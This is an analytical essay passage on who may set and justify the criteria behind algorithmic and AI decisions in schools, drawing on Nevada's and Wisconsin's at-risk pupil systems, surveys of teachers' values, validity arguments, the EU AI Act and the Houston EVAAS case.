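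## Who may set the criteria, and how they can be justified

If the school decides that four points of maths matter more than the band, B can fairly ask why the school's view should override hers. The head could justify this criterion by appealing to a theory of flourishing (maths will help B to have a good life), an overlapping consensus (people of every outlook agree maths is important), a fair democratic procedure (the governors voted for the policy) or professional judgement (teachers know best).

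Nevada's dispute over whether extra money should follow poverty or the risk of not graduating is a useful test of all four.

### A theory of flourishing

Brighouse and colleagues base their six capacities on the idea of a life that goes well. An official who shared their view would ask which of Nevada's pupils have the worst prospects of such a life. A poor pupil who is on track to graduate may still have had little chance to learn an instrument, or to see how people get a council to listen to them. That counts against a formula that leaves out her poverty, but the theory doesn't determine how much funding she should get.

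Many liberals object to this justification because they think the state should be neutral between ways of living. To promote flourishing, a government has to decide which lives are good enough to promote, and it spends the taxes of people who disagree. One reply, which Brighouse has defended in other work, is that neutrality is the wrong standard for children, who can't yet choose for themselves and need guidance. But the six capacities describe the adults schools hope to produce, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

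Brighouse and colleagues' focus on *opportunities* to flourish suits adults, who are responsible for how they use them. A seven-year-old isn't responsible in that way, so it matters more whether her life is going well now. In one version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Colin Macleod, two schools prepare pupils equally well for adulthood, but only one puts on plays and runs clubs. A parent who cared only about preparation would have no reason to prefer either school, yet most parents would choose the one with the plays. Nevada's graduation score could not measure this difference between the schools.

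### An overlapping consensus

The philosopher John Rawls used the term *overlapping consensus* for agreement on principles that people with different moral and religious outlooks can each accept for their own reasons. Such a consensus is deeper than the agreements Sunstein describes, in which people settle a particular case without addressing principles.

One published criticism of Brighouse and colleagues is that their framework should rest on a consensus of this kind. People who think justice concerns the distribution of resources, such as money, can value the six capacities as resources useful for almost any plan of life. Pluralists, who believe in several basic values that don't derive from a single one, can accept the six as they stand. Those who believe in flourishing lose nothing, because the list stays the same. A school board could then use the list without first settling what makes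 a life good.

This is a good defence of the list, but it rests on a prediction about what reasonable people could accept, not on evidence of what parents do accept. Personal autonomy is the most likely point of disagreement, because some religious families don't want a school to encourage their children to question the life they were born into. Rawls looked for consensus only among reasonable views, so a state that relied on his idea would have to decide whether those families were being unreasonable, and they would hardly see that decision as neutral.

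In Nevada, the two sides could agree on all six capacities and still disagree about which children should get the money to develop them. Agreeing on which goods matter doesn't settle how to distribute them. At most, it might lead both sides to fund a minimum first, such as making sure nobody leaves school unable to read.

### A fair democratic procedure

A vote can give people a reason to accept a decision they think is wrong, provided they had a fair chance to influence it and can try to reverse it. Nevada meets these conditions fairly well, because its legislators defined at-risk pupils in law as the fifth who most need help to graduate. People who preferred the old rule know who changed it and can campaign to change it back. A parent whose school has bought a ranking from a supplier has no such option.

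The legislators decided only the aim and the cut-off, so the vote gives authority only to those. A model determines which pupils are in that fifth. If a technical revision gave absences more weight and moved thousands of pupils off the list, nobody would have voted for the result. A fair procedure would send such revisions back to an elected or public body, with an estimate of how many pupils would gain or lose a place on the list.

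Voting also has familiar weaknesses that matter more than usual in education. Pupils can't vote, and families who move often or work at night are less likely to attend a hearing. A majority could approve a formula that neglects a small group of disabled children. Those children would still have a legitimate complaint, which is why most democracies protect some rights from majorities.

### Professional judgement

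A teacher may know that a pupil with perfect attendance spends every evening looking after her father. No statewide formula would pick this up, so teachers have a strong claim to decide exceptions and to judge what kind of help will work.

Teachers have a weaker claim to decide what the help is for. A surgeon can tell a patient what an operation is likely to achieve, but the patient decides whether the result is worth the pain. Similarly, classroom experience doesn't make someone an authority on whether a state owes more to poor children or to children who are failing. Nevada's teachers also have an interest in the answer, since it affects their schools' budgets. Professionals disagree about values too, as Autenrieth's panel did about whether an AI system should comfort a distressed pupil.

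The four grounds therefore suit different decisions. A legislature is the right body to decide who has first claim on public money, and it can use a list of goods that people accept for different reasons. Teachers should be able to make exceptions. A theory of flourishing is most useful for checking what everyone else has left out. B herself may have the best claim to choose between maths and music, at least if she is old enough to understand what she would be giving up.

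### Asking people what they value

Surveys are an inexpensive way to find out what teachers value. In *Responsible AI in Education* (2025), Yin, Karumbaiah and Acquaye asked 98 American schoolteachers about five values: fairness, safety, transparency, students' autonomy and the AI system's performance. Each teacher read about one randomly chosen imaginary tool, which either graded work, supported science lessons or helped to manage a classroom.

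The teachers rated how important each value was, chose what to do in a classroom situation, and chose between two values in conflict. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −2 to 2 and averaged them for each value. A teacher who called transparency very important (+2), picked a less transparent course of action (−1), and strongly preferred transparency to safety (+2) would score 1 for transparency.

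| Value | Median score |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 1.5 |
| Safety | 1.5 |
| Transparency | 1.0 |
| Student autonomy | 0.5 |
| Performance | 0.5 |

Fairness and safety scored significantly higher than autonomy and performance. When two criteria conflicted directly, teachers clearly preferred fairness to performance. One said that if fairness meant reviewing essays by hand, "it's my job to do so". They were almost evenly split between transparency (42 per cent) and safety (41 per cent). Between autonomy and performance, 40 per cent chose autonomy, 29 per cent chose performance and the rest considered them equally important. This difference could be due to chance.

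The ranking is less informative than it looks. When a teacher chose fairness over performance, the scoring raised fairness and lowered performance by the same amount, so a single answer counted twice toward the gap between them. No question made teachers choose between fairness and safety, the two values they care about most, so a developer can't use the survey to decide which of these to put first. The researchers also chose the five values themselves, drawing on guidelines from technology companies and the EU. A teacher who cared most about whether children enjoyed the lesson could say so only in the comments.

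Teachers gave all five values higher scores when they rated importance than when they decided what to do. Yin and colleagues call this a value-action gap and suggest that practical constraints may explain it, though their data can't show why it arose. The gap may partly reflect the format, since teachers can rate every value "very important" but have to give something up when they choose between actions. If so, the choices are a better guide for setting criteria than the ratings.

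Teachers rated transparency more than half a point lower for the science and classroom tools than for the grading tool, and teachers of older students rated it higher. The age difference makes sense, because a 17-year-old may need to know why she lost marks, while a long explanation could overwhelm a seven-year-old. A single national ranking of values would not reflect these differences between tools and age groups. The sample came mainly from the researchers' contacts and local schools, and about three-quarters of the teachers were women, so the figures may not hold for American teachers in general.

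*Deliberative panels* try to correct a weakness of surveys, which record what people think before they have heard the other side. In the version that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings and time to question experts and one another, and then survey them again. A school could do something similar on a small scale by drawing twenty pupils, parents and staff by lot, showing them the scores and likely gains of pupils A to D, and asking who should get the tutor and why. Their reasons would be as useful as their votes. If most of them chose B because she had further to go than C, the school would learn that they cared about more than the pass mark. But twenty people can't represent a whole school very precisely, and a confident speaker may sway the rest.

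*Participatory design* brings people in while a tool is still taking shape. Utterberg Modén, Leino Lindell and colleagues (2024), in *The Challenge of Incorporating End-User Values into Design*, describe a project with ten teachers, ten principals, ten students and ten educational developers from Swedish secondary schools. After an introduction to AI and bias, participants described what they did to make school fair and sketched how they might use AI. The researchers looked for tensions in what they said and found three:

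- lessons tailored to each student, or a classroom where students work and talk together;
- quick analysis by AI, or the understanding a teacher gains by spending time with students;
- detailed data about students, or respect for their privacy.

They then made paper mock-ups, which they call *provotypes* (short for provocative prototypes), to bring out these conflicts. Participants criticised and redesigned the mock-ups.

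The mock-ups gave participants something specific to argue about, which revealed more than a list of principles would have. Participants insisted that a teacher's personal contact with students was irreplaceable, but they were willing to accept AI monitoring of progress that came close to surveillance if it stopped anyone from falling behind. Utterberg Modén and colleagues suggest that participants put a good education for everyone above students' privacy. Students' views matter most on this point, but the paper describes the closing discussions as being among teachers, principals and developers, with designs from the earlier sessions as prompts. All participants had volunteered because AI interested them, which may have made them more willing than most to accept monitoring.

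Even a perfect account of what people value would not by itself justify a criterion. If most parents in a town wanted the best teachers to go to the top set, the school should take that into account, but the children in the bottom set would still deserve a reason for the decision.

### What a justification should contain

Educational testing already has a method for setting out such reasons. A *validity argument* gives the reasons and evidence for using a score to make a particular decision. The American measurement specialist Michael Kane, who did most to develop the idea, breaks the route from a performance to a decision into steps, each of which needs support. Suppose a school uses one essay to choose pupils for the top English set. It assumes that:

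1. the mark reflects the quality of this essay;
2. the pupil would get a similar mark for other essays;
3. essays written for a test show how well she writes elsewhere;
4. pupils who write well should be in the top set.

High agreement between a program and human markers mostly supports the first step. The fourth step is partly a claim about values, because some people think a top set should be for the pupils who would benefit most from it, and others think there should be no sets. An argument fails if any step fails. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, similarly ties validity to the proposed use of a score.

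Guidance on AI in testing tends to concentrate on the earlier steps. Johnson (2025), in *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, sets out the principles of ETS, a large American testing organisation. Developers should define the population a system will serve, train it on representative data, check for bias and keep reviewing it. They should also disclose which human decision or other target the system is meant to reproduce. Developers who followed this sound advice would avoid many measurement gaps. But Johnson counts a difference between groups as unfair only when it goes beyond real differences in the construct, which assumes somebody has already chosen the right construct. The principles also include using AI to support educational objectives, but they provide no method for choosing between objectives that conflict.

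A justification that covers that choice needs six parts: the intended use, the value claim, the evidence, the likely consequences, the rejected alternatives and a review date. Wisconsin's dropout warning system serves as an example here. The middle column below is an invented statement that the state could have published.

| Part | What Wisconsin could have written | How well it stands up |
|---|---|---|
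| Intended use | Counsellors will use the list to decide which new pupils to talk to first, and for nothing else. | Middle schools in Racine used it to choose pupils for a programme that removed some from class. |
| Value claim | Pupils at the highest risk should get attention first, even if others would gain more from it. | Many people would agree, but the state seems to have adopted this view without arguing for it. |
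| Evidence | Given one pupil who will graduate on time and one who won't, the score ranks them correctly about 80 per cent of the time. | This is good evidence about risk. It is no evidence that talking to a counsellor helps. |
| Consequences | The high-risk label should lead to more graduations. | The best estimate was a gain of 4.8 percentage points, but the true effect could have been zero. |
| Alternatives rejected | The state considered helping whole schools instead of listing pupils. | It would have needed a good reason to reject this, since it might have produced as many extra graduates without labelling children. |
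| Date for review | The scores will stop after three years unless the state can show that they help. | The system ran for 11 years, and a careful estimate of its effect appeared only in the last of them. |

The weakest point is the step from identifying pupils at risk to helping them, and a more accurate model would not have strengthened it. Writing the statement would have made that obvious in 2012. The state could then have shown the scores to randomly chosen schools for the first year and compared their pupils with those at the other schools.

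The value claim is also the part outsiders could most easily dispute. A parent doesn't need to understand a regression to disagree with "even if others would gain more from it". A full statement takes time, so a school should match the effort to the stakes. An app that picks the next spelling exercise may need only a few lines, while a system that affects admission or funding needs all six parts and someone independent to check them.

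### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) divide the educational part of the Act's list into four uses:

- deciding who gets into a school, college or training course, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating learning outcomes;
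- assessing what level of education is appropriate for a person;
- monitoring students to detect prohibited behaviour, such as cheating in tests.

The classification depends only on the supplier's intended purpose. A university can't avoid a high-risk classification by having a person confirm each score, because under the draft guidelines human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. A supplier can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. The four high-risk uses don't include dropout prediction by name, so a tool like Wisconsin's might count as high-risk only if its supplier intended it for one of them, such as deciding which level of course a pupil should take.

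Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the date for the systems on this list is now 2 December 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the British law firm Lewis Silkin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight as the reason.

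The Act's duties mainly concern accuracy and oversight. The European Commission describes their purpose as making sure that systems "perform accurately and as intended", which leaves the supplier to decide what is intended. The rules on technical documentation come closest to requiring reasons, since a supplier must record what the system is designed to optimise and the rationale for its main design choices. But this record is for regulators, and a supplier could comply by writing that the system predicts on-time graduation as accurately as possible, without explaining why graduation matters more than learning. People affected by certain high-risk decisions will also have a right to an explanation of the system's role, which is not the same as a justification of its aim.

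The 2026 regulation also lets organisations that use high-risk systems, not just those that supply them, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A school could now check whether a system wrongly flags one group more often than others, but it would still have to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable flags across groups.

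The legislators did make a value judgment in one part of the Act. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidance limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. Software that watches pupils' faces for boredom is illegal, while a chatbot that responds when a pupil types that he feels stupid is probably legal. Schools can't justify the banned software by its effect on engagement, because the legislators have already decided that no such gain would justify the intrusion.

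Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, commercial software that estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and used the ratings in decisions about dismissal. The formula was a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a US federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their claim of unfair procedure to trial, because a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong and nobody outside the company could find out. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

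The judge rejected the teachers' other main argument, that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be a rational basis for such decisions. Under American constitutional law, a government may use an imprecise method as long as it has some rational link to a legitimate aim. The ruling therefore supports a right to check a calculation, but not a right to a good reason for choosing test results as the measure of a teacher. It also concerned employees' interest in keeping their jobs, so a pupil who missed a tutoring place would have a much harder case.

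The newest official inquiry is narrower still, covering AI in college admissions and scholarships. Tim Walberg, who chairs the US House Committee on Education and Workforce, requested it on 7 September 2026 from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency. In his letter, he mentions reports that some colleges use AI to make final decisions, or are considering it, and notes that applications through one shared platform rose by 5 per cent in a year to 9.4 million. He asks how colleges use AI, how they ensure that its outputs are accurate and impartial, and how they deal with applicants who use AI themselves.

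The letter imposes no duties on colleges and includes no question about what they are trying to select for. A college could give a full and honest answer about accuracy while its software reproduced an idea of merit that nobody there had ever defended. But a college can hardly show that an output is accurate without saying what the output is supposed to measure, so a careful investigator could use the question about accuracy to find that out.

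### Objections to explicit criteria

A written criterion can be too rigid. Georgia State's advisers helped one student by planning a timetable with classrooms close together, which no sensible list of criteria would have included. But software without a stated criterion is just as rigid, because it applies the same target to everyone, and it gives a teacher no stated purpose to cite when she wants to make an exception. If a school has written that tutoring is for the pupils who will gain most, she can argue that a pupil whose mother has just died will gain more than his record suggests. The school should let her make that exception and record her reason. If teachers make the same exception ten times in a term, the criterion probably needs to change.

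People can also exploit a criterion once they know it. Ofqual kept the details of its 2020 model from Parliament before results day partly for this reason. The risk comes mostly from revealing the evidence a school uses, not the aim it states. A university can announce that it values persistence without revealing which phrases raise an essay's score. A school that gives priority to pupils with little help at home could rely on what teachers know as well as on a form that any parent can fill in. Some attempts to do well on a criterion are also welcome. If a school tests fluent reading with a book the child hasn't seen, the best way to prepare is to learn to read. Secrecy also favors well-connected families, who often find out how a system works anyway.

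Numbers can make a criterion look more exact than it is. Suppose a school estimates that one pupil would gain 10 points from tutoring and another 12, and that each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The chance that the second pupil would gain more is only about 64 per cent. The school would do better to treat the two as tied and use a second criterion, such as how much help each pupil gets at home, or draw lots. If the result also depends on the exact weights the school gives to different goods, the governors should discuss the choice of weights openly, because it can't be settled by the formula.

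The objection that explicit criteria favour articulate people is harder to answer. Parents who write well can quote a criterion in an appeal, and those with time to attend a panel can help write it. The problem affects research too, since graduate households dominated the San Francisco interviews.

A school can reduce this advantage by choosing panel members by lot, paying them, providing interpreters and asking pupils for their views with no adults from the school present. Short cases also help, because someone who wouldn't write about distributive justice may still have a firm view on whether B or C should get the tutor. Staff should also review decisions about pupils whose parents haven't complained, because otherwise the right to challenge a decision will mostly benefit families who are used to challenging schools.
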